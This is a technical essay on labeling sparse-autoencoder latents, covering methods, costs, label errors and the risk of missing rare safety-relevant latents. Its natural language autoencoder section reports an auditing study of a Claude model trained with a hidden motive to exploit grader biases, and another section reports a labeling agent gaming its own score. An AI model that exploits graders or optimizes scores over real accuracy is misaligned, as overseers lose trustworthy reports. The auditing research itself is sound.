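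The loss would also have been easy to miss. If the researchers had applied the filter from the start, they would have judged only 17 latents and seen more than half of them pass. One remedy is to spend part of the budget on latents chosen at random from below the cutoff. A random 50 of the 124 rejected latents would have included about three that pass, enough to reveal the loss, though perhaps not which kind of latent the filter was losing.

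Ranking latents by change works best for explaining a new behavior, since something in the model must have changed to produce it. It is much less suitable as a general safety check, because a harmful tendency already present in both versions of a model would show no change and rank near the bottom, however serious it was. Ranking by prediction would also place that tendency low if the examples omitted the harmful case or included it only alongside a superficial clue such as punctuation.

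Selecting latents by residue precision kept four of the five functional-site detectors because those four happen to be active mostly on one or two amino acids. The kinase latent could not qualify for labeling because it was active on fewer than 20 residues in the whole dataset, too few for the researchers to calculate a score they trusted.

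## Explaining a latent when someone asks about it

Ranking latents requires guessing which ones people will need. On-demand labeling avoids this by labeling a latent only when someone asks about it and saving the label for the next person.

Labeling latents only when someone asks about them avoids waste, since most of the latents in a dictionary of 30 million will probably never come up in anyone's work. The label can also come from a better explainer than was available two years ago, and Neuronpedia has already had to rewrite many of its old labels for Gemma 2. The person asking often has a prompt that the explainer can use too. That would help with latents like the "synergy" one, since a label written in advance would probably not describe its role in the prompt about Michael Jordan.

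### From a question to a stored label

The procedure fits in a short algorithm:

1. Receive a query, which is either a particular latent or a text.
2. If it is a text, run it through the model and the dictionary and list the active latents. Keep the strongest, or those with the most influence on the output.
3. Look for stored labels and return any that are good enough.
4. For each remaining latent, fetch stored excerpts on which it is active. If there are none, run a body of text through the model to find some.
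5. Give the excerpts to an explainer model, along with the user's text.
6. Score the label on excerpts the explainer has not seen.
7. Store the label with its score and the name of the explainer, so that later users can decide whether to trust it or replace it.

The second step limits the cost. With around a hundred latents of a cross-layer transcoder active on each token, a 20-token prompt could involve up to 2,000 of them. At the tenth of a cent per label that Patel and colleagues paid, labeling them all would cost about two dollars before any scoring. The third step saves more as the store of labels grows. Latents that activate often turn up in most queries, so their labels soon get reused, although Smith and colleagues found that these latents also tend to be the hardest to explain.

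### The cost that cannot wait

Waiting until someone asks about a latent defers only the calls to the explainer and the scorer. As with any partial labeling, a team still has to train the dictionary first. In principle it could also put off the search for excerpts, but that would be inefficient. To find 40 excerpts for a latent that is active on one token in a million, the team would have to run about 40 million tokens through the model. Running the model is most of the work, and the same run could collect excerpts for every other latent in the dictionary. Practical systems therefore collect excerpts once, in advance, and keep the results. Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and related data.

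People can use the site to look up individual latents in that store. A latent's page shows the excerpts that activate it most strongly, the words it promotes, and a box where visitors can test whether their own text activates it. Visitors can request a label there or through a programming interface, or run the same labeling code themselves. They can also start from a prompt and generate an attribution graph. Lin reported in June 2025 that users had generated almost 5,000 of these.

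Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* documents one labeling method. The explainer receives the 24 tokens around each strong activation, the most strongly activating token, and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most. The prompt has few instructions and relies on the explainer's judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used this method to label a Gemma 3 transcoder. Some of the labels look useful, such as "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations", but another is just "M". In one case the site stored hundreds of words of the model's working notes, which break off mid-analysis.

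The latents in that list are close neighbors in one dictionary, so their labels probably came from a batch run and not from visitors' requests. But a visitor's request could produce a bad label in the same way. Once that label is stored, the third step of the algorithm finds it and no one writes a better one. A system that reuses labels therefore needs to check them before storing them, even if this makes the first user wait.

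### Finding a latent that has no label

The main weakness of this approach is that searching label text cannot find unlabeled latents. Someone who searches for "deception" will see only latents that earlier users asked about, with no sign that others exist.

Neuronpedia offers a partial remedy. A user can enter a passage, and the site runs it through a model and lists the latents that activate most strongly. The search covers unlabeled latents too, and the user can then request labels for any that look interesting.

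The user has to supply a text that contains what they are looking for. That is easy for the Golden Gate Bridge but harder for deception, because a passage about lying may activate different latents than a model telling a lie. One passage is rarely enough, so the user also needs contrasting texts like those Templeton and colleagues used. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden behavior but does not know what triggers it cannot supply such a text.

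### Asking the model about its own latent

Researchers can also save money by explaining a latent without excerpts. A latent's decoder direction is a vector of the same kind as the model's activations, so a researcher can insert it into a prompt and ask the model what it means. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the model's activation at "X" with the latent's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength. This method doesn't require a text corpus or a larger model.

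If the strength is too low, the model gives contradictory answers, and if it is too high, it gives generic ones about a word or phrase that refers to something. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated 32 explanations per latent at different strengths and used a formula to pick the best three. According to a judge model, these matched Neuronpedia's labels about 54 percent of the time. The researchers also examined 100 cases where the judge had found no match and concluded that, on a strict reading, only the self-explanation was right in 20 and only Neuronpedia's label in 21. Neuronpedia's labels are a weak standard, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from a few excerpts.

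The model also tends to describe a word's meaning when the latent responds to its spelling. For a latent active on words that begin with "Char", the model's answers suggested "charity" and "charming". Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it helped in such cases.

Later work made the method more reliable by training it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, left the language model unchanged and trained a tiny adapter that transforms the vector h before insertion:

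f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector, and together they have 4,097 learned values for Llama 3.1 8B. The vector b is the same for every latent, yet it accounts for about 85 percent of the improvement over untrained methods. It seems to determine the kind of answer the model gives, while h supplies the content.

Pepper and colleagues trained the adapter on existing labels, then compared its labels with those. In their main test, a model writes new text from a label, and the label succeeds if the latent is active anywhere in that text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter's labels succeeded 70 percent of the time and the training labels 50 percent. On the usual detection test, using the smaller Llama, the two sets tied. The text-writing test suits on-demand labeling because it needs no stored excerpts, but it is lenient, since any activation counts.

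Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to describe the original's latents. With 1,024 labeled latents per layer, 0.8 percent of the training data, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 percent of the performance it had with all the data. Qwen3 8B, a different model of the same size, reached only 35 percent of its own full-data performance, which was lower than the copy's. A team that had already labeled a random sample of latents from each layer could reuse those labels as training data.

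Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because Llama 8B's explanations of itself were better than the much larger Llama 70B's explanations of it. But the gap depended on how they connected the two models. After they trained a mapping between the models' activations, Llama 70B matched Llama 8B on simulation scores for SAE latents (45.2 to 45.1), though it still did worse on whole activations. So the model that labels latents may not need to be the one they come from, provided it can read that model's activations.

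Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tested how well a trained explainer labels latents it has never seen. They fine-tuned the later layers of Gemma 3 27B on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter. The explainer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52 percent of the time on new latents from the same dictionary, and 64 percent on a smaller dictionary for the same layer that was not used in training. A team could therefore train the explainer once and use it on later dictionaries without searching for excerpts again.

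Agreement was much lower elsewhere, at most 27 percent on ordinary latents near the end of the 27B model and at most 20 percent at any layer of the 1B model. Disagreement does not always mean that a label is wrong. For a latent whose strongest token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's label is about lasting and eternal states, and the trained explainer's label is "forever". Still, a user who asks about one latent cannot tell whether it falls in the half that agrees, so a label written this way needs a test before anyone relies on it.

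### Describing a latent by its effects

A latent's direction also affects which words the model produces next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used this in two cheap methods. The first, VocabProj, takes a single matrix multiplication:

w = W · LayerNorm(d)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An explainer then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in w. The second method, TokenChange, raises the latent's activation on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' scores change most.

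Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the labels an output test and an input test. In the output test, they raised the latent's activation while the model wrote text, and a judge tried to pick that text out of three sets using only the label. For latents from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 56.5 percent of the time with VocabProj labels and 49.2 percent with labels from excerpts, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In the input test, a model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the latent. Labels from excerpts did better on this test, though a label that combined the two methods that need little compute was only 3.5 points behind. Labels that drew on both excerpts and output tokens did best on both tests.

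The text that activates a latent and the words it promotes can show different parts of what it does. One latent is active mainly on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, so it probably helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents with good labels of both kinds, the two labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In the rest, one label generalized the other or added to it. Lin gives an example from Neuronpedia of a latent whose old label was a mix of locations, political words and code. The words it promotes are all cities, and a newer method that uses those words labeled it "cities".

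Output tokens are also useful when there are no excerpts to fetch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream latents and 9 percent of the MLP latents. Most of the successes came from a single token at the start of a text, so some of these latents may not represent anything interesting.

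A team could make unlabeled latents partly searchable by using the same multiplication to list the top tokens for a whole dictionary. Searching those lists would find a latent that promotes "Texas" but could miss one that responds to Texas and promotes something else. VocabProj also works poorly in early layers, and neither method can describe something that no word expresses, such as a token's position in the text.

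### Describing an activation without a dictionary

A newer method removes the need for latents altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error:

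error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. The text takes the place of the SAE's list of latents, so the method has no fixed dictionary and no labels to write. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals.

That formula doesn't require readable text. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which taught the verbalizer to write plain English, and added a penalty to keep it from drifting. In early runs without this training, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

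The descriptions have already helped researchers investigate a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Its verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model were treating the user as someone who was not really an English speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples.

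In a more controlled test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known biases in the system that graded it, and an AI auditor had to find that motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the grader's biases, so labeling its latents, in advance or on demand, could not have supplied that idea.

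The main danger is that descriptions often include false details about the text, such as quotations that do not appear in it. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim that recurs over several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. A user can check claims about the text but usually not claims about what the model was thinking.

A latent's label applies to every later prompt, while a verbalizer's description covers one token in one text and is of little use for the next question. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

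Neuronpedia has tried to get reusable labels from the same tool by giving the verbalizer a latent's direction in place of an activation. This is cheaper than using a frontier explainer and doesn't require choosing which excerpts to include. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call it "super unscientific" and say they do not know why it sometimes works. The verbalizer was trained on whole activations, which mix many latents, so a single direction is unlike anything it was trained on. Lin and Chanin also tried the reverse, giving existing labels to the reconstructor to see whether it produced the latent's direction, and the scores were almost always very bad. There is not yet enough evidence to treat these labels as more than a hint.

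### Spending more on one latent

If only a few latents need labels, a team can put more work into each one. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in a mentored research program called SPAR, tested whether this helps. They first checked 50 labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, for latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven did not describe the range of activating text well, seven left out that the latent was about the next token, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

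They then built an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate one latent at a time. It could sample excerpts from the whole activation range, write sentences to test a hypothesis, steer the model with the latent, score a draft label and save notes. Each latent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, which is roughly 400 to 1,700 times what Patel and colleagues paid for a label. Human interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia's tools for testing prompts and steering. The comparison covers 27 latents:

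| Measure | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Latents won | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The embedding test measures how close a label is in meaning to the activating excerpts. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary gives scores of 82 percent for the agent, 84 for Delphi and 58 for the experts, but 58 is the experts' score on detection alone, and their average was 67.6. The agent and Delphi are effectively tied, with 13 wins each on only 27 latents.

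The experts' low scores reflect problems with the tests more than with the experts' labels. For one latent, Delphi's label was "so far", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59. For another, the expert worked out that the latent predicts a word related to applications and scored 55, while Delphi described the input text and scored 85.5. The qualifications in more careful labels seem to make them harder for the scoring model to apply.

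The agent also learned to optimize for the score. It rarely used its steering tool, because knowing a latent's effect on the output did not raise the detection or fuzzing score. It made 45 attempts at rewording one latent's label to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

A team that wants high scores should make several inexpensive attempts at each label and keep the best, as Transluce did with its 25 candidates per neuron. For the roughly 15 percent of latents that are mainly about the next token, showing the explainer the words the latent promotes takes little effort and addresses the error directly. Extra effort may not help with some latents. For the five whose activations were spread most thinly over different tokens, even the best labels averaged only 77 percent.

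A full investigation makes more sense when someone is about to act on a label. Delphi once labeled a latent as responding to the word "on", and the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns about television. An auditor deciding whether a latent signals deception would want such a correction, and should test the result by changing the latent's activation and watching what the model does. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might investigate better, but as long as labels are chosen by detection and fuzzing, much of what it learns will not affect the choice.

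## Many cheap labels or fewer careful ones

Cost is the usual argument for labeling only some latents, but testing a label costs far more than writing it. A small model can write a label for a fraction of a cent, so labeling even a very large dictionary without testing the labels can cost less than a researcher's monthly salary. However, an untested label may leave out much of what the latent responds to.

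### Published prices

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that a million labels would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That October, Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million labels with Llama 3.1 70B. They priced fuzzing scores separately, at $676 per 100,000 latents with Llama and $6,200 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares labels written in one attempt with labels from an agent that tests its draft on new prompts and revises it up to four times. With GPT-4o mini, the average cost per latent, over 26 latents, was $0.0002 for a single attempt and $0.0061 for the agent. The table converts these and two other published prices to a common unit.

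| Date | Source | What the price covers | Model | Per million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | One label | GPT-4o mini | $160 |
| July 2024 | EleutherAI | One label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 |
| Oct. 2024 | Paulo and colleagues | One label | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 |
| Oct. 2024 | Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing score only | Llama 3.1 70B | $6,760 |
| Oct. 2024 | Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing score only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $62,000 |
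| Oct. 2024 | Choi and colleagues | 50 candidate labels, all scored | GPT-4o mini and a small scorer | $46,000 |
| May 2026 | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | One label | GPT-4o mini | $200 |
| May 2026 | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Label tested and revised | GPT-4o mini | $6,100 |
| Aug. 2026 | Patel and colleagues | One label, plus grouping | GPT-5 mini | about $1,000 |

Most of the cost difference between the cheap and expensive rows comes from testing the labels. Scoring a label by fuzzing over 100 excerpts takes 19,600 input tokens, about 20 times as many as EleutherAI's pipeline used to write one. EleutherAI published a much lower price for scoring, $125 per million latents with GPT-4o mini, but that price covers only five excerpts per latent.

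Transluce's cost of $0.046 per neuron looks high because it covers 25 candidate labels for each direction of each neuron. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels for $15,951, and the GPU time to score them cost $5,174. Each candidate cost less than a tenth of a cent, including scoring.

The $200 figure is probably too low. The scoring prices that Paulo and colleagues give for Llama work out to about 34 cents per million input tokens. At that rate, the 40 excerpts used to write each label would cost about $435 per million latents, not counting instructions or output. A labeling budget based on the $200 figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but the error would matter little in a budget that also includes scoring.

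### What 30 million labels would cost

At the Llama prices, labeling all 30 million latents in Anthropic's largest Haiku transcoder would cost 30 × $200 = $6,000. Fuzzing scores would add 300 × $676 = $202,800, for a total of about $209,000. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, the scoring alone would cost $1.86 million.

The same money could instead pay for labeling the latents involved in individual prompts. At 60 cents for an attribution graph of about 585 latents, $6,000 would pay for 10,000 annotated graphs, and $209,000 would pay for roughly 348,000. At these prices, a team would have to study thousands of behaviors before full coverage became cheaper.

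However, the comparison mixes two explainers. Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which cost them about five times as much per latent as the Llama price. At their rate, 30 million labels would cost about $31,000, the same as labeling about 51,000 graphs. That number of graphs is 30 million divided by 585 labels per graph, because the price per label cancels out when both sides use the same explainer. The 60 cents per graph also covers grouping the latents, which a team with a fully labeled dictionary would still have to do for each graph.

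Graphs also share latents, so a team that stores its labels should pay less for its second graph about state capitals than for its first. Even after a million graphs, it could not have paid for more than 30 million labels. Storing labels therefore removes much of the financial risk of starting small. Labeling everything in advance can still be cheaper per label, because OpenAI charges 30 to 40 percent less for requests that can wait several hours, and a researcher looking at a graph may not want to wait.

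Labels for one dictionary do not carry over to the next, because a new training run produces a different set of latents. A team that wants every latent labeled therefore has to pay again each time it improves its dictionaries or moves to a new version of the model. Labeling the roughly 1.05 billion latents of Gemma Scope 2 once would cost about $210,000 at the Llama price, and fuzzing scores would add about $7.1 million.

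These prices exclude the cost of running the model to collect excerpts, and a poor choice of text can waste the labeling budget. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of general web text through Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the latents in the larger dictionary were never active, and 30 percent were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to what the SAE was trained on, those shares fell to 1 percent and 15 percent.

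### What the same work costs in late 2026

Cheap models have become cheaper since 2024. The next table estimates the cost of the same work at current prices. It assumes 963 input and 30 output tokens per label, as EleutherAI measured, and 19,600 input and 249 output tokens per fuzzing score. The GPT prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the price of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models.

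| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One million labels | One million fuzzing scores | Both, for 30 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (Flex) | $0.05 / $0.25 | $56 | $1,042 | $33,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (batch) | $0.08 / $0.30 | $86 | $1,643 | $52,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $2,226 | $41,690 | $1.3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $8,904 | $166,760 | $5.3 million |

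The Luna figures use Flex, a half-price tier that OpenAI is winding down, and would double at the standard rate. At that rate, labeling and scoring 30 million latents would still cost only about $66,000, less than a third of the 2024 price with Llama. Caching would lower the cost further, because about 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens in a fuzzing test can come from a cache, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price for those.

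These estimates may be low for models that reason before they answer. In Patel and colleagues' work, GPT-5 mini wrote about 366 tokens per latent, including the grouping, while the estimates here assume 30. Prices can also rise. Simon Willison, a software developer, reports that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, to double on December 1, 2026, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

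Labeling every feature is already cheap if the labels aren't tested. A 16,384-latent dictionary costs about $3 to label at the 2024 Llama price and about $110 to score, so it makes little sense to leave most of it unlabeled to save money. Even 30 million untested labels cost only a few thousand dollars, which is little for a team that expects to search them. Full coverage is still expensive when a team wants a strong model to test every label, or wants labels for every dictionary in a large collection.

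Cheap labels also do not lower the cost of reading the graphs. An experienced person needs an hour or two for each graph, so reading 10,000 of them would take at least 10,000 hours and cost far more than the annotation.

### What labels get wrong

Cheap labels are usually written from the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly, which can hide part of what the latent does, as happened with the "buffer" latent. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are better than those written from the whole activation range at ruling out text that does not activate the latent, but worse at recognizing text that activates it weakly. When someone searches a database, they may miss a relevant latent if its label is too narrow, and they will get irrelevant results if labels are too broad.

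Excerpts can mislead even careful experts. When Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, they thought one latent represented sums ending in 5. It actually responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. These sums always end in 5, so the text that follows the latent's activations fits both labels. The researchers could see the difference only after plotting the latent's activity for every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99. Few concepts can be checked this completely, and the researchers worried about how many errors they would make with dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal.

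The same thing can happen with ordinary text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a latent whose one-attempt label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The excerpts were in informal French, but only the agent's revised labels mentioned this, so a search for French would have found the latent only under a revised label.

### When the latent is the problem

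A correct label can still mislead if the latent is unreliable. Someone who reads the label "harmful requests" will probably assume that the latent is active on most harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by measuring sensitivity, the probability that a latent is active on new text that resembles its activating excerpts.

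For each latent, they showed 15 excerpts, without any label, to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of one million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 on the usual interpretability test. Of those, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

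The new texts seem to be a fair test. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real excerpts, compared with 83 percent of real excerpts. One known cause of such failures is that a narrower latent activates in place of a broader one on some texts. For example, a "math" latent may be inactive on algebra problems because an "algebra" latent is active there.

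Only about 6 percent of the interpretable latents had sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so most labels in that group are probably safe to read in the ordinary way. But average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The true figures may be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues could test only latents with at least 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens, and they dropped those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own excerpts. These filters removed 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

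A better explainer would not make these latents more reliable. At most, it could produce a label that makes their unreliability clear to the reader, such as "some harmful requests". Tian and colleagues also found in early experiments that adding an automated label to the excerpts made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent. They suspect that the labels were sometimes too general, so the excerpts were a better guide on their own.

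### Using labels to predict activations

If every label were accurate, a language model could read a passage and the labels, work out which latents should be active, and so replace the SAE's encoder. Researchers would then have a plain-language description of one layer of the model being studied. EleutherAI tested how far its labels fall short of this, using an SAE with 131,000 latents for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B.

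For each 32-token passage, Llama 3.1 8B read the labels of latents and judged whether each latent was active on the last token. It judged every latent that was active there and 1,000 that were not. Llama recognized 42 percent of the active latents when the labels were written from the whole range of activations, and 34 percent when they were written only from the excerpts with the strongest activations. It usually recognized the most active latents, which matter most for rebuilding the model's activations.

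Llama correctly identified roughly 90 percent of the inactive latents. Only about 50 of the 131,000 latents are active on a given token, so a 10 percent error rate produces about 13,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 600 of the latents Llama flagged would be active. EleutherAI estimates that a model would have to correctly identify 99.9 to 99.99 percent of inactive latents, which would leave between 13 and 131 false alarms.

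Making Llama more cautious did not solve the problem. When the researchers counted only the judgments in which Llama was more than 99.9 percent confident, it still flagged about 170 latents, and they almost never included an active one. Llama's predictions of activation strength from the labels also had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values, even when the researchers asked only about active latents.

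This test is much harder than most uses of labels require. The encoder computes exactly which latents are active, so nobody needs labels for that, and a researcher reading an attribution graph sees only latents known to be active. The result matters more for the enumerative safety argument, which requires labels that reliably predict when each latent will and will not be active. It also shows why a good detection score can be misleading. The standard test uses equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, so a 10 percent false-alarm rate lowers a label's score only a little. In real text, where latents are rarely active, the same rate would produce far more false alarms than correct predictions.

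### Where more money helps

Using a stronger explainer is the simplest way to spend more on each label, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's, and that both scored about as well as labels written by a person. They had tuned their prompts for Llama, so Claude might have done better with prompts tuned for it. Asking Llama to reason step by step before writing a label did not raise the scores significantly either.

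Writing several labels and keeping the best has stronger support. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best label rises quickly over the first few attempts, then levels off smoothly. After they trained GPT-4o mini on earlier winning labels, its best label from 50 attempts matched the score of the best from an estimated 150 attempts by the ordinary model. A team labeling millions of latents could recover the cost of that training, but a team labeling a few hundred probably could not.

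Marin-Llobet and Ferrando make a case for testing and revising each label. They ranked each latent's original label and its revisions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Up to four revisions competed against each original, so a revision would win about 80 percent of the time even if all five labels were equally good. Gemini's and Claude's percentages are therefore close to chance, and GPT-4o mini's original labels beat its average revision. The agent may still be useful, because the best of five labels is usually better than the first, but the comparison does not show that its tests led to better labels than five independent attempts would have. A revised label also takes about three minutes, compared with seven seconds for a single attempt, which matters if someone is waiting.

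The cost of such an agent is also uncertain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando project $0.124 per latent with GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the five models they list. But their projection for GPT-4o mini, $0.002, is a third of the cost they measured, so the real cost for GPT-5.4 could be closer to $0.40. At that price, labeling 30 million latents would cost about $12 million.

Scoring labels seems worthwhile because it helps readers judge which ones to trust. In EleutherAI's simulation experiment, giving Llama 8B each label's fuzzing score raised the share of active latents it recognized from 42 to 58 percent. Switching to the much larger Llama 70B instead raised that share to only 44 percent.

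A team can reduce the cost of scoring proportionally by using fewer excerpts. Fuzzing 30 million latents with 20 excerpts each instead of 100 would cost about $41,000 at the 2024 Llama price. The embedding test is cheaper still, at about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings, less than half that of fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the embedding scores to pick out labels that need another attempt, and they might be good enough for that.

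Some improvements take almost no extra compute. In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini writes labels in a small formal language instead of free text. A label must state whether the latent responds to an exact string, any form of a word or any word from a category, and it can add a context such as politics. For one latent, this replaced a long description of a number sequence indicating "a year, time, or numeric reference" with the exact string "54".

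Across 100 latents per layer in three sets of dictionaries, these labels scored about as well as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels from a method like Paulo and colleagues'. A stricter format makes labels easier to compare and prevents vague wording from hiding uncertainty, but it does not make them more accurate.

### Sending hard latents to stronger models

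Since some latents are much easier to label than others, a team could use cheap methods for the easy ones and save its money for the rest. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested a version of this in which two cheap methods label every latent and an agent investigates those where the labels disagree.

Some latents may not need a language model to label them. EleutherAI looked for latents with 20 or fewer distinct tokens among the strongest 80 percent of their activations. To check whether the surrounding text mattered, the researchers put each token among 19 random ones and ran the sequence through the model. If the latent was still active, a list of its tokens would describe it well. In GPT-2, a substantial share of early-layer latents passed.

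A more detailed proposal came out of a disappointing 2026 experiment on 40 random latents from a dictionary for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each latent in three ways, once from the five excerpts that activated it most strongly and twice from a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations on those excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the labels. All three methods scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, and on an embedding test about 40 percent of labels were closer in meaning to the wrong excerpts than to the right ones.

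The test's split was flawed, because the labels were written from the five strongest excerpts and scored on the next ten. For one latent, the strongest excerpts were about selling products on Redbubble, an online marketplace, while the weaker ones included release notes for a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit. No label based on the first group could have predicted the second. The split probably doesn't explain everything, though, because the tidier "buffer" label also came from the strongest excerpts and still scored well above chance across the whole range of activations. The experiment covered only 40 latents from a single dictionary, so it is weak evidence about labels in general.

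The proposal is to measure how similar a latent's excerpts are before paying for a label. An embedding model turns the text around the strongest activation in each excerpt into a vector, and the latent's score is the average similarity over all pairs of excerpts:

score = average of cos(E(wᵢ), E(wⱼ)) over all pairs i ≠ j

Here wᵢ is the stretch of text from excerpt i, E is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine similarity. The method computes one score for the text leading up to the activation and another for the text after it. If either score is high, the latent probably responds to or predicts something simple, and a token counter or small model can label it. If both are low but the whole passages are similar, a frontier model writes the label. If the whole passages also differ, the latent goes to a person.

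Nobody has tested this scheme or chosen its cutoffs, but it could save a lot of money. Suppose that 70 percent of 30 million latents are easy, 25 percent need a strong model and 5 percent need a person. Using GPT-6 Luna for the easy ones and GPT-6.2 Astra for the hard ones would cost about $68,000, compared with $267,000 for using Astra on all of them. But the last 5 percent is 1.5 million latents, which would take a person 90,000 hours at the 3.6 minutes that Transluce's expert spent on each neuron. In a full dictionary, these latents would have to stay unlabeled. Human labeling makes more sense for an attribution graph, where 5 percent of 585 latents is about 30.

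The scheme could also send the wrong latents to the cheap model. It judges difficulty from the strongest excerpts, so a latent with simple strong activations and varied weak ones would look easy. The zinc-site latents in the protein model would probably look easy too, because nearly all their activations are on one or two amino acids, even though their most useful label describes the context. A team could measure how often this happens by also sending a few hundred randomly chosen "easy" latents to the strong model and testing both sets of labels on excerpts from the whole activation range.

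## The risk of missing rare features that matter for safety

A team could label much of a dictionary cheaply and accurately and still leave unlabeled the one latent that would have alerted it to a problem. People usually call such a latent rare, which can mean either that the dictionary contains very few latents of its kind or that the latent is hardly ever active. One of a handful of latents about secrecy could be active in thousands of conversations a day, while latents that are almost never active can make up a large part of a dictionary. The team has to label more of the dictionary to find a latent of an uncommon kind, and has to run more text through the model before anyone can label a latent that is seldom active.

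### Ten latents among 30 million

Suppose that a dictionary of 30 million latents contains ten that an auditor would want to know about. If a team labels a random share s of the dictionary, its chances are very nearly

P(at least one of the ten) = 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

P(all ten) = s¹⁰

| Latents labeled at random | Share of the dictionary | At least one of the ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
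| 1 million | 3.3% | 29% | practically 0 |
| 7.8 million | 26% | 95% | practically 0 |
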